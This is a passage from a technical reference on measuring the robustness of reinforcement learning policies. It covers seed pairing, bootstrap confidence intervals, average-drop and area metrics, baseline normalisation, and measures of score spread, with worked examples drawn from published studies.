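With the policies frozen, the tester uses the same list of random seeds for the test episodes at every strength and for every policy. The runs are then paired, so episode 7, for example, always starts from the same posture. The starting state and the perturbation need separate random number generators, because otherwise switching on the noise may also change the starting posture. RobustRLlib gives each perturbation its own random stream. For Gaussian noise, the tester can also draw one set of numbers with standard deviation 1 and multiply it by the strength, so that the noise has the same pattern at 0.05 and at 0.20.

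Pairing helps because it removes luck that both sides of a comparison share. For n pairs of scores with standard deviations σ₀ at strength zero and σₖ at strength k, the variance of the average difference is

Var(mean difference) = (σ₀² + σₖ² − 2ρσ₀σₖ) / n

where ρ is the correlation between the two scores of a pair. Independent runs have ρ = 0, which leaves only the first two terms.

In the example with 20 episodes per seed, the variance of a seed's average is 145 at each strength. With five seeds and different policies at the two strengths, the variance of the drop would be (145 + 145)/5 = 58, so its standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate) would be 7.6 points. If the tester uses the same five policies at both strengths, the seeds' variance of 100 cancels, provided the noise lowers every policy's score by about the same number of points. The variance falls to (290 − 200)/5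 = 18 and the standard error to 4.2. If the shared starting postures also account for half of the episode variance, the standard error falls to 3.0. The gain will probably be smaller at high strengths, where a robot that stumbles early soon ends up in situations that never arise in the undisturbed run.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured the effect in a simulated economy of 100 households, in which a program learned tax policy with and without a basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlation between paired outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. With one of the training objectives, the basic income lowered an index of wealth inequality by 0.039, with a paired 95% confidence interval of −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same 44 simulations as unrelated gave an interval of −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Sharma tentatively suggests that a given seed tends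 to lead to the same broad tax regime whether or not a basic income is available.

Pairs from separate trainings may not be so highly correlated. Agarwal and colleagues trained DER 100 times on Atari video games, then repeated the trainings with the same 100 seeds. The two sets of scores were only weakly correlated, because graphics processors do not reproduce a computation exactly. Giving two algorithms the same training seeds may therefore do little to correlate their scores. Pairing does no harm if the correlation is zero, but a negative correlation makes the paired estimate less precise than one from independent runs. A sweep of frozen policies avoids this problem because it tests the same policy at every perturbation strength.

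The tester should record the raw score of every episode, along with its training seed, perturbation draw, perturbation strength and episode number. Anyone can later calculate any of the three metrics from these records, at any layer, but a single fall can't be recovered from a table of averages. The report should also give the count at each layer, for example "5 training seeds, 20 episodes per seed and strength, new noise at every time step", because "100 runs" could mean 100 policies or 100 episodes of one policy.

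### Confidence intervals for a mean or a drop

A common mistake is to pool all the episodes and treat them as independent. With five seeds and 20 episodes each, the usual formula applied to 100 pooled scores gives a standard error of √(1000/100), or 3.2 points. But the 20 episodes of a seed share one policy, and if that policy is unusually good, all 20 scores are too high together. The correct calculation divides each variance by the number of independent draws behind it:

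√(100/5 + 900/100) = 5.4

The mistake gets worse with more episodes per seed. With 1,000 episodes per seed, the pooled formula gives a standard error of 0.45, while the true value is 4.5. Miller found a similar effect in real data from DROP, a reading test in which many questions refer to the same passage. The standard error that accounted for this grouping was about three times the naive one.

The bootstrap handles this by resampling whole seeds. It estimates how much a result would vary in new experiments by drawing repeatedly from the data of the one that took place. For a mean or a drop, the steps are:

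1. Calculate each seed's average score at every strength, including zero.
2. Draw as many seeds as the experiment had, with replacement. Each drawn seed brings its averages at all strengths, and a seed that comes up twice counts twice.
3. Calculate the mean, the drop at one strength or the average drop from the drawn seeds.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times and sort the results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

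Keeping each seed's baseline score with its perturbed scores during resampling preserves the pairing between them. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* uses this kind of resampling interval, with 50 training seeds and 50,000 resamples, and takes the differences between methods seed by seed.

Suppose five policies from the same algorithm lose 15, 19, 22, 24 and 40 points at noise 0.15. The average loss is 24 points, and the bootstrap interval runs from about 18 to 33. This interval is too narrow because five seeds can hardly represent all the policies the algorithm might produce, and drawing more resamples doesn't add new policies. The interval based on Student's t distribution, which allows for the small sample, runs from 12 to 36. It assumes that the losses follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, which the 40-point loss gives us reason to doubt.

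*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends using the bootstrap by default and checking the distribution to see whether a t interval is justified. With only five seeds its shape is hard to judge, so it seems safer to report the wider of the two intervals alongside all five losses. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for the mean score on a single Atari game need at least 20 to 30 runs to come close to their nominal 95% coverage, and that on many games 30 runs were not enough.

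The bootstrap can't measure uncertainty when every seed gives the same result. If 50 out of 50 policies learn a task, every resample gives 100%, and the interval has no width. *Temporal-Causal Inference* uses a Wilson interval here, a standard formula for proportions, and gets 92.9% to 100%.

Resampling only the seeds also leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of episodes. If all five policies face the same 20 starting postures and noise patterns, those 20 are a small sample too, and an easy set raises every policy's score. Drawing both the seeds and the episode numbers with replacement in every resample accounts for both sources. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), a study of models trained on long records of people and households, shows how much a second source can widen an interval. In one comparison, resampling only the households gave a difference of 0.0037 with an interval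 from 0.0004 to 0.0075. Resampling the five training seeds as well widened the interval to −0.0031 to 0.0128, and the study reports the comparison as a null result.

To evaluate one finished policy, the tester holds the training seed fixed and resamples that policy's episodes, keeping each perturbed episode paired with its unperturbed counterpart. The resulting interval can be narrow and correct, but it doesn't include how much the results would vary if someone trained the policy again.

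### The interquartile mean

Much of the current practice in reporting comes from Agarwal and colleagues and their software library, rliable. They trained each of several algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games and scored each training run by its average over 100 episodes. They then drew small subsets of these runs to see what a study with only a few runs would have found. Most published results on this benchmark came from three or five training runs, and the variation between subsets was often large enough to change which algorithm looked better.

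"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends reporting confidence intervals instead of single figures, plotting the whole distribution of scores, and using the interquartile mean as the main summary. The interquartile mean is the average of the scores that remain after the lowest and highest quarters are discarded. It is less sensitive than the mean to a single exceptional training run or game, and it varies less between small experiments than the median does. Both properties help when comparing algorithms to find which one usually does better.

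In a search for failures, the lowest quarter of scores is what matters. Policy A scored 10, 85, 88, 88 and 89 at noise 0.15. With five scores, the usual software discards one at each end, which gives an interquartile mean of 87, compared with an ordinary mean of 72. The drop from the baseline of 95 shrinks from 23 points to 8, and the result no longer reflects the fall. A study that follows the procedure of Agarwal and colleagues would lose the fall even earlier, when it averaged the episodes of each training. Their appendix does offer the mean of the lowest quarter of runs, although its purpose is to follow progress on the hardest games. For a robustness test, it would make sense to report the interquartile mean only together with a measure like this or the raw scores.

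Their intervals also benefit from the number of games. They resample the trainings separately within each game (a stratified bootstrap). Ten trainings on each of 26 games provide 260 scores, enough for good intervals on the overall result. A sweep of one robot with five perturbation strengths and five seeds gives 25 averages, but they come from the same five policies, so treating them as 25 independent results would repeat the pooling mistake.

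### What recent studies report

For their main comparison in RobustRLlib, Chen and colleagues train every algorithm with five seeds, freeze the final checkpoint and test each policy for 20 paired episodes per condition. One algorithm instead keeps its own rule of selecting the best checkpoint, which may give it a small advantage. Their tests on a simulated humanoid and a robot arm use three seeds and 128 episodes. They average the episodes within each seed and report the mean and standard deviation across seeds. The battery-inserting robot uses a single fine-tuned model, so its results can't show how much a second fine-tuning would differ.

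The humanoid tests use 384 episodes per condition, compared with 100 in the main comparison, but they may be no more precise because they use three seeds instead of five. With the standard deviations assumed above (10 for seeds and 30 for episodes), the standard error of the mean would be 6.0 for the humanoid tests, which have 128 episodes per seed, and 5.4 for the main comparison, which has 20.

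Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2024), in *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, follow rliable's recommendations. They train policies under normal conditions, test them over a range of noise levels, and plot the interquartile mean with 95% stratified bootstrap intervals. These curves are a fair way to compare how their method and competing methods usually degrade, but they are poor evidence of how often a policy fails badly, for the same reasons that apply to Policy A.

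None of these designs has enough seeds to rank algorithms that are close together. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose the number of seeds from the difference a study needs to detect and the error rates it can accept. In the running example, with 20 episodes per seed and independent trainings, measuring the difference between two algorithms to within 3 points takes about 124 seeds for each, and measuring it to within 1 point takes about 1,100. This agrees with *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, which says that reliably identifying the best algorithm takes hundreds to thousands of seeds per task. Someone who only has to judge one finished policy doesn't need more seeds, because they can get more precision by running more test episodes, which usually take far less compute than another training.

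## Average drop from the unperturbed baseline

The baseline m(0) is the same in every term of the average drop and comes out of the sum:

D = m(0) − (1/K) × Σ m(k)

The average drop, D, is the baseline minus the mean perturbed score. A small D doesn't by itself show whether a policy scores well under perturbation or scores badly even without it.

### Areas and weights

If the strengths are evenly spaced, D also approximates the average gap between the baseline and the degradation curve. That gap is the area between a horizontal line at the baseline and the curve below it, divided by the width of the range. This amounts to estimating the area with one rectangle per step, as tall as the drop at the right-hand end of that step. If the curve falls steeply near the end, the last rectangles are much too tall.

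The trapezoidal rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines, so each step contributes the average of the drops at its two ends. For Policy A these averages are 0.5, 2.5, 13.5 and 54 points, and their mean is 17.6, compared with a D of 28.25. The gap would shrink on a finer grid, but it is large with only four strengths, so a published "area" needs a note on how the tester calculated it.

Both are special cases of a weighted average drop:

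D_w = Σ w(k) × [m(0) − m(k)], where the weights w(k) add up to 1

On an uneven grid, the trapezoidal weight of a strength is half the distance between its two neighbours, divided by the width of the range. The last strength's weight is half the last step, divided by the same width. Strength zero gets the remaining weight, and its drop is zero. Suppose the tester adds a noise strength of 0.175 to Policy A's sweep and finds a mean score of 41, exactly on the straight line between the neighbouring points. The plain average drop rises from 28.25 to 33.4 although the curve hasn't changed, while the trapezoidal average stays at 17.6.

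If the tester knows how often each strength occurs in use, those frequencies are better weights, and D_w becomes the expected loss per episode. With noise of 0.05 in 70% of episodes, 0.10 in 20%, 0.15 in 9% and 0.20 in 1%, Policy A loses 4.4 points on average. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed frequency of rare, severe noise. If the strongest noise occurs in 5% of episodes instead of 1%, and the mildest in 66% instead of 70%, the average loss is 7.8 points.

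The choice of axis can also weight the average. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* uses Robust-AUC, the area under the curve of 10% quantiles divided by the width of the parameter's range. In one task, a cart has to swing a pole upright, and the damping of the hinge runs from its training value of 0.000002 up to 0.2. The test values are spread uniformly, so nine tenths of the area comes from damping above 0.02, ten thousand times the training value. Ordinary training scored 137 out of a possible 1,000 on this test, and the study's method scored 170. Neither score is much use for judging how a policy handles a slightly stiffer hinge. A logarithmic axis would give every tenfold increase in damping the same weight.

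Robust-AUC also subtracts no baseline, so higher is better and a good undisturbed score raises it. Using the lowest of Policy A's five scores as the 10% quantile gives a Robust-AUC of 59.9. The same area under the mean scores is 77.4, and the gap comes mostly from the single early fall at noise 0.15. On the study's walking task for a four-legged robot, Robust-AUC under changes in floor friction was 684 for ordinary training and 970 for the new method. Part of that difference could in principle come from undisturbed performance. The study limits this risk by strengthening each robust training method only until performance on the ordinary task starts to suffer.

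### Points, percentages and a random policy's score

A drop in points is easy to interpret on one task, but a 20-point drop on a 100-metre track isn't comparable to a 20-point drop in a video game. The usual remedy is the relative drop, which divides the drop by the baseline score. This assumes that a score of zero means no skill. On many tasks, a policy that acts at random scores well above or below zero, so its score is a better zero point.

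Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used a drop of this kind. They altered 17 Atari video games in 32 ways by overwriting values in the game's memory. Most of the changes made a game easier or affected only its appearance. The agents had trained on the original games alone, and each of them played 30 episodes of every version. The performance change is

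PC = [(M_mod − R_mod) − (M_orig − R_orig)] / |M_orig − R_orig|

where M is the agent's score and R a random policy's score, each in the modified or the original game. A value of −100% means that the agent does no better than random play in the modified game, and anything lower means that it does worse.

Every agent's overall score fell significantly on the modified games. IMPALA, which held up best among the agents that learn directly from the screen image, still lost more than half of its performance in 10 of 15 games. By contrast, in a study with 128 participants, human players did better on the modified version in 13 of the same 15 games.

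The four rows below show all three forms, calculated from scores in these tests. Losses are written as positive numbers, as elsewhere in this reference. DQN and MDQN are related algorithms.

| Game, change and agent | Agent's score | Random policy's score | Drop in points | Share of baseline | After subtracting random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, passive opponent, DQN | 19 → −15 | −20.6 → −20.6 | 34 | 179% | 86% |
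| River Raid, new colours, MDQN | 15,340 → 234 | 1,534 → 1,476 | 15,106 | 98% | 109% |
| Asterix, "obelix" version, MDQN | 5,116 → 4,594 | 219 → 2,063 | 522 | 10% | 48% |
| Bowling, "top pins" version, DQN | 34 → 41 | 63 → 90 | −7 | −20% | 70% |

In Pong, the score is the points won minus the points lost, from −21 to 21. A loss of 179% has no sensible meaning on this scale, and the percentage depends on where zero falls: adding 21 to every score would change it to 85%. DQN kept 5.6 points of its 39.6-point advantage over random play. Blüml and colleagues attribute the failure to a shortcut. The opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so agents learn to infer the ball's position from the paddle, but in the modified game the paddle stands still after returning the ball.

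In the River Raid row, the relative drop understates how badly MDQN degraded. MDQN scored only a sixth as much as a random policy, so the 2% of its baseline score left after the 98% drop does not show that it kept any skill.

Even the corrected drop of 48% is probably too low for Asterix. The random policy's score rose about ninefold in the modified game, and human players' scores rose fifteenfold, presumably because the new version awards more points for the same achievements. Subtracting the random score corrects for a constant added to every score, but not for a change in how much each point is worth. If a point in the modified game is worth a ninth of an old one, MDQN lost about 95% of its advantage over random play. When a perturbation changes the scoring, any drop is hard to interpret, so it is better to count something whose value stays the same, such as levels completed.

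The Bowling row depends on a doubtful score for random play. Blüml and colleagues measured 63 in the original game, but they also list an earlier published value of 23. With 23 as the reference, DQN's advantage in the original game is only 11 points, and the loss rises from 70% to 555%, even though the agent's raw score went up. A random policy takes very little compute to run, so there is little reason to use an imprecise reference score.

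Ordinary percentages have the same problem when the baseline is near zero. In Fishing Derby, where the score can also be negative, one modification lowered DQN's score from 32 to −90 and that of C51, another relative of DQN, from 5 to −84. DQN lost 122 points and C51 lost 89, but as shares of the baseline, the losses are 381% and 1,780%. C51 therefore looks almost five times worse even though it lost fewer points.

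Small baselines can also distort the result when a tester averages percentage drops over training seeds. Suppose one seed's score falls from 90 to 81 and another's from 10 to 2. The relative drops are 10% and 80%, which average 45%, but the combined score falls from 100 to 83, a drop of 17%. Using the combined score is usually safer on a single task because a badly trained seed can't dominate it. The report should state which calculation it uses.

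### A weak baseline leaves little to lose

A policy that ignores its input loses nothing to sensor noise. Imagine a walking robot that repeats the same leg movements whatever the sensors report, and falls after 30 metres every time. Its average drop is 0, while Policy A's is 28.25, although Policy A's mean perturbed score of 66.75 is more than twice as high. The random policy in Pong is a real example, with −20.6 against both opponents. (The formula of Blüml and colleagues gives 0/0 for it, which at least nobody will mistake for robustness.)

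Policies with some skill can benefit from the same effect. Rodić (2025), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions*, a bachelor's thesis, compared four variants of the algorithm PPO on two simulated tasks. One task was CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole. Each variant had five training seeds, and each policy ran for 100 episodes at every noise strength from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. The thesis summarises each curve by a normalised area:

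AUDC = (area under the degradation curve) / (width of the range × m(0))

The share of the baseline that a policy keeps on average is 1 minus its relative average drop. For Policy A, this share is 0.81, calculated with the trapezoidal rule.

Recurrent PPO, a variant of PPO with a memory of earlier observations, scored highest on CartPole. The table below shows how its mean return differed from that of ordinary PPO.

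| Noise strength | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent minus ordinary PPO | −229 | −248 | −259 | −63 | +121 | +132 |

Over the five nonzero noise strengths, Recurrent PPO scored 63 points lower on average than ordinary PPO, but its average drop was about 166 points smaller because its baseline was 229 points lower. Ordinary PPO started near 500 and had much more room to fall, dropping to about 160. Recurrent PPO did clearly better at noise of 0.4 and above, but the area score mixes that advantage with the effect of its low baseline.

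The thesis's results section gives Recurrent PPO the best area on CartPole, but its conclusion gives the best area on both tasks to a variant trained with noise. The printed formula for discrete noise levels also doesn't match the integral. Under that formula, a policy that lost nothing would score 0.1 instead of 1, so the reported scores of around 0.8 must come from some other calculation. Testing an area measure on a flat curve before reusing it can catch this kind of error.

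A low baseline doesn't explain every small drop. In *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained policies on recorded data from two versions of a simulated robot, one with restricted joints. They then tested the policies on robots with altered joint ranges or body shapes. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. On HalfCheetah, their method DROCO fell from 67.4 to 54.4 under a mild change to the joints, a loss of 13 points, or 19.3%. Two rival methods, OTDF and IGDF, each lost more than half of their baseline score.

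OTDF's undisturbed score was 79.6, so after losing more than half it had less than 39.8 left. IGDF, which started at 47.6, had less than 23.8. DROCO therefore had the highest perturbed score as well as the smallest drop, but this conclusion depends on the type of perturbation. The training data already included a robot with altered joints. Under a mild change of body shape, which the data did not include, DROCO's loss was larger, at 42.1%.

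| Method | Undisturbed score | Score after a mild change of body shape | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROCO | 67.4 | 39.0 | 28.4 | 42.1% |
| OTDF | 79.6 | 29.9 | 49.7 | 62.4% |
| IGDF | 47.6 | 10.0 | 37.6 | 78.9% |

IGDF lost fewer points than OTDF but a larger share of its score, so the absolute and relative drops rank the two methods in opposite orders. OTDF is the better choice for use on the altered robot, because it scores about three times as much there. Qiao and colleagues define robustness during testing as the degree of degradation from the clean environment, so their measure always depends on the baseline. The undisturbed scores had standard deviations of 2 to 6 points across five seeds, small enough to detect these gaps but not much narrower ones.

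The mean corruption error, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019, is an older, related measure from image classification. It adds up a classifier's errors over five severities of a corruption such as blur or fog, divides the sum by that of a fixed reference network, and averages the results over the types of corruption. Because the divisor comes from another network, a classifier can't get a better result by scoring poorly on clean images. A second version first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it measures the drop from the baseline but again depends on that baseline.

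The baseline also needs a precise measurement, because any error in it goes straight into D. With n independent runs at each strength and the same variance σ² everywhere, the variance of the average drop is

Var(D) = (σ²/n) × (1 + 1/K)

With four nonzero strengths, the baseline contributes four fifths of the variance in the average drop. The most efficient plan would put half of all runs at strength zero. The robot tests in LIBERO-MOR put a far smaller share there, with 200 undisturbed episodes and 13,200 perturbed ones per policy. If the episodes are independent, a baseline success rate of 95% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, compared with about 0.4 for a perturbed rate near 50%. Pairing the runs removes part of the baseline's error, but a small number of extra undisturbed episodes would reduce it further.

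### Different curves with the same average

Two policies have a baseline of 95 metres. One loses 20 metres at each of four increasing noise strengths, and the other loses 0, 0, 0 and 80, so both have an average drop of 20 metres. Which is better depends on how often the strongest noise occurs. If it makes up a quarter of the noisy episodes, the expected losses are equal, and if it is rarer than that, the second policy loses less on average. A buyer who can't accept an 80-metre drop might still choose the first.

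Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, make a similar point about change over time. They describe three hypothetical agents over a series of episodes in steadily worsening conditions. All three have an average return of 10, but one stays level, one declines slowly, and one starts with the highest returns and ends with the lowest. An average over the whole period hides that the third agent is the worst choice for the future.

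The average drop would distinguish these particular agents. If the third starts at 15 and falls steadily to 5, its mean loss from its starting score is 5 points, while the level agent's is 0. But when the baselines are equal, as with the two policies above, the objection applies in full to the average drop. Subtracting a baseline therefore changes which agents the problem affects but does not remove it.

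Fujimoto and colleagues recommend plotting performance over time. If the tester controls when the shift begins, they also recommend running the same agents with the same random seeds but without the shift. In a deterministic simulator, this shows what would have happened otherwise. But they rank two algorithms by the cumulative difference, summed over episodes, at the end of the experiment. Very different curves can have the same sum, so the plots are still essential.

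In an average, gains under some perturbations can also offset losses under others. Blüml and colleagues tested four separate modifications of StarGunner, a space shooting game. The modifications have no common scale of strength, but the arithmetic is the same as for a sweep.

| Change in raw score | No mountains | Simpler bomber | Simpler flyers | Static mountains | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
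| i-DQN | −82% | 0% | +24% | −3% | −15% |
| DQN | −14% | +9% | +297% | −21% | +68% |

i-DQN, another variant of DQN, lost 15% on average because its score nearly collapsed in one version and a gain in another only partly offset that. DQN appears to have improved by two thirds on average, although it did worse in two of the four versions. Both gains came from the version where enemies stay still ("simpler" in the table), which makes them easier targets. Scoring well against them does not help a policy that fails without the mountains.

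Counting every gain as zero stops gains from cancelling losses and would give DQN an average loss of 9%. It also introduces a bias, because random errors then count only when they look like losses. If each measured drop has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points, a policy with no real loss will show an average loss of about 2 points. Reporting gains and losses separately avoids both problems.

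The drop in score may leave out part of the damage. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) measures the drop for an agent that manages congestion on a simulated power grid by subtracting its perturbed total reward from its unperturbed total reward, averaged over 35 episodes. Under random measurement errors, the agent mostly kept more than 90% of its reward. Its reward per action fell much further because it intervened more often to achieve nearly the same result, and those interventions would cost money on a real grid.

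Tjhay and colleagues also calculate the area between the two reward curves, plotted against time instead of perturbation strength. The area per 1,000 steps was 146 for one setting of the random errors and only 109 for an adversary trained to mislead the agent, even though the adversary cut the total reward to less than 30% of normal. A likely reason is that a blackout ends the episode, so the area excludes any reward lost afterwards. A sweep of perturbation strengths on a walking robot would have the same defect if the tester averaged the reward per step and ignored how early the robot fell.

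### What to print beside the average

The baseline should come first, in points and with its uncertainty, because readers need it to convert a drop into the remaining score. If the report uses percentages, it should also give a random policy's score under every condition. The full degradation curve should come next, as a table of means or a plot with a marker at every tested strength. With the curve, readers can apply their own weights, recalculate the drop with a more suitable formula, or find the strongest noise that still leaves an acceptable score.

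The steepest step is the largest fall in the mean score between neighbouring perturbation strengths. It distinguishes the two policies with equal average drops, since it is 20 points for the steady policy and 80 for the one that collapses. If the strengths are unevenly spaced, the tester should divide each fall by the width of its step, or a gradual decline across a wide gap will look like a sudden collapse. The report should also state which two strengths the steepest step falls between.

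For Policy A, all of this fits into a short entry:

- **Baseline:** 95 points, from five episodes of one policy
- **Mean scores:** 94, 91, 72 and 10 at noise of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20
- **Average drop:** 28.25 points, or 30% of the baseline, with equal weights
- **Steepest step:** 62 points, between noise of 0.15 and 0.20

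## Spread at a fixed strength

The spread measures how predictable the score is at one strength. At noise 0.10, Policy A's spread is 2.2 points, so the mean is a good forecast of the next run's score. At 0.15, the spread is 34.7 points, and the mean of 72 isn't close to the score of any of the five runs.

A policy can score consistently but badly, as Policy A does at strength 0.20, where its spread is 3.8. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) reports an extreme case with the Ant. With noise added to their parameters, one algorithm's policies had returns that hardly varied between episodes but averaged only 6, compared with about 5,156 in the standard setting.

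### Why the spread rises and then falls

For success-or-failure scores, the formula √(p(1 − p)) gives these spreads, where p is the probability of success:

| Probability of success | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

As the perturbation gets stronger, p moves from left to right across the table, so the spread rises to 0.50 and then falls. A policy that fails once in 100 runs has a spread of 0.10, and so does one that succeeds only once in 100.

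At first, the spread rises much faster than the mean falls. When the failure rate goes from 0 to 1%, the mean falls by only 0.01, but the spread reaches a fifth of its maximum. A rising spread can therefore be an early sign of failures, if the tester makes enough runs to catch one. The spread peaks only when half the runs fail. In a coarse sweep, though, the highest measured spread may be at a strength where failures have just begun, as with Policy A at 0.15.

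The same formula works for graded scores that form two clusters if you multiply it by the gap between them. At strength 0.15, Policy A's four good runs averaged 87.5 points and its failed run scored 10, so the gap is 77.5. The spread, calculated with n as the divisor, is about 77.5 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 31.0. Differences among the good runs add almost nothing to it.

Any score with a lowest value a and a highest value b also has a limit on its spread. For a mean of m, the spread can be at most √((m − a)(b − m)), which it reaches when every run scores either a or b. The spread must therefore be small when the mean is close to a or b.

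| Strength | Mean | Spread, dividing by n | Largest possible spread | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 0.6 | 21.8 | 3% |
| 0.05 | 94 | 1.4 | 23.7 | 6% |
| 0.10 | 91 | 2.0 | 28.6 | 7% |
| 0.15 | 72 | 31.0 | 44.9 | 69% |
| 0.20 | 10 | 3.4 | 30.0 | 11% |

For success-or-failure scores the share is always 100%, however good the policy is. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) describes a simulated hospital task in which a policy chooses treatments and scores 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise. Random treatment choices save 78% of patients and the best possible policy saves 88%, which gives spreads of 0.41 and 0.32. Episode outcomes are highly unpredictable even under the best policy, presumably because some patients die whatever the treatment.

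In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) turn the spread into a measure of consistency. They divide the variance of success-or-failure outcomes by its maximum of 0.25 and subtract the result from 1, which simplifies to (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect consistency score. They chose this deliberately to measure reliability separately from capability, so the score should be reported with the success rate.

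Rabanser and colleagues ran agents based on 15 language models five times on each task. For most models, consistency rose or fell steadily as the tasks got harder, although the researchers had thought it might be lowest at medium difficulty, as the formula suggests. One possible reason is that the three difficulty levels covered only one side of the peak in spread, as Policy A's sweep would if it stopped at 0.15. Five runs tend to overstate consistency. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task has a true consistency of 0.64, but 59% of the time it will succeed in all five runs and have a measured consistency of 1.

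### How many runs the spread needs

A standard deviation from a few runs is very imprecise. If the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval runs

from s × √((n − 1)/χ²₀.₉₇₅) to s × √((n − 1)/χ²₀.₀₂₅)

where s is the measured spread and the two χ² values are the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of the chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The factors for 5, 10 and 100 runs appear in GraphPad's *The confidence interval of a standard deviation*, and the formula gives those for 30.

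| Runs | Lower limit | Upper limit | Interval if the measured spread is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 × s | 2.87 × s | 6.0 to 28.7 |
| 10 | 0.69 × s | 1.83 × s | 6.9 to 18.3 |
| 30 | 0.80 × s | 1.34 × s | 8.0 to 13.4 |
| 100 | 0.88 × s | 1.16 × s | 8.8 to 11.6 |

Policy A's spread rises from 1.6 at noise 0.05 to 2.2 at 0.10, but the intervals are 0.9 to 4.5 and 1.3 to 6.4, so the rise could easily be chance. With five independent runs at each strength, one spread has to be about 3.1 times the other for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With 30 runs at each strength, a ratio of 1.45 is enough.

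These intervals are unreliable when some runs fail outright. Minitab's *1-Sample Standard Deviation Test* warns that the chi-square method can be extremely inaccurate for skewed or heavy-tailed data. For Policy A at 0.15, the method gives an interval of 21 to 100, although the true standard deviation of scores between 0 and 100 can't exceed 50.

The method can also understate the spread. If the robot has a one in five chance of falling early at 0.15, a third of all five-run tests will contain no fall. In those tests, the measured spread will be about 2 and the interval about 1 to 6, while the true spread is about 31. A bootstrap of Policy A's five scores gives an interval of roughly 0.4 to 43, because a third of the resamples leave out the fall. This interval better reflects how little five runs can establish, but a bootstrap of five runs without a fall would be as misleading as the formula.

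Reporting the failures separately from the other runs is usually clearer. For Policy A at 0.15, the report could state that one of the five runs ended in an early fall, with a 95% Wilson interval of 4% to 62% for the fall rate, and that the other four scores had a spread of 1.7. The tester should define an early fall before the sweep, for example as anything under 50 metres.

### Spread and standard error

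Many published results are written like "72 ± 15", where the 15 could be a standard deviation or a standard error. The standard error of the mean for n independent runs is s/√n, so Policy A's spread of 34.7 over five runs at strength 0.15 gives a standard error of 15.5. With 100 runs and the same spread, the standard error would fall to 3.5, but the score of the next run would be no easier to predict.

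More runs make the measured spread more accurate but don't push it towards zero. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) calls it a misuse to report standard errors or confidence intervals as a measure of variation, because they shrink with more runs and so make an algorithm look steadier in a large study than in a small one. If the runs are independent, a reader who knows which quantity a paper reports can convert it to the others. An unlabelled ± could be a standard deviation or a standard error, which differ by a factor of √n, or ten for 100 runs.

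Even a correctly labelled standard deviation can mislead readers who treat "mean ± spread" as the range of normal behaviour. For Policy A at 0.15, that range is 37 to 107, which includes impossible scores and leaves out the fall. Tanaka and Mahmood found the same problem in real data. They trained PPO 100 times on a pendulum swing-up task, and about 30% of the runs failed with scores near 0, more than one standard deviation below the mean.

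A band of one standard deviation either side of the mean leaves out the failed runs whenever the scores form two tight clusters and fewer than half of the runs fail. If failures score 0, successes score 1 and p is the fraction of runs that succeed, the lower end of the band is p − √(p(1 − p)), which is above 0 for any p above 0.5. The standard deviation is still large in such cases. With 30% failures, it is 46% of the gap between the clusters. Tanaka and Mahmood conclude that the standard deviation tends to understate variation, but the mistake is to read the band as though the scores were normally distributed.

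Scores may not be normally distributed in most cases. Tanaka and Mahmood trained PPO and SAC, another common algorithm, 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. Only about 32% of the results showed no significant departure from normality in a standard test. Each score averages all the episodes of a training run, including the early ones, so the figure doesn't apply directly to frozen policies, but it is still a good reason to plot the individual scores.

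### Measures that resist outliers

Some researchers prefer measures of spread that a few extreme scores can't dominate, such as the interquartile range (IQR) or the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from their median. At strength 0.15, Policy A's scores are 10, 85, 88, 88 and 89. The quartiles are 85 and 88, so the IQR is 3. The distances from the median of 88 are 78, 3, 0, 0 and 1, so the MAD is 1.

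| Measure | Noise 0.10 | Noise 0.15 | Noise 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2.2 | 34.7 | 3.8 |
| Interquartile range | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Median absolute deviation | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 5.2 | 63.8 | 8.8 |

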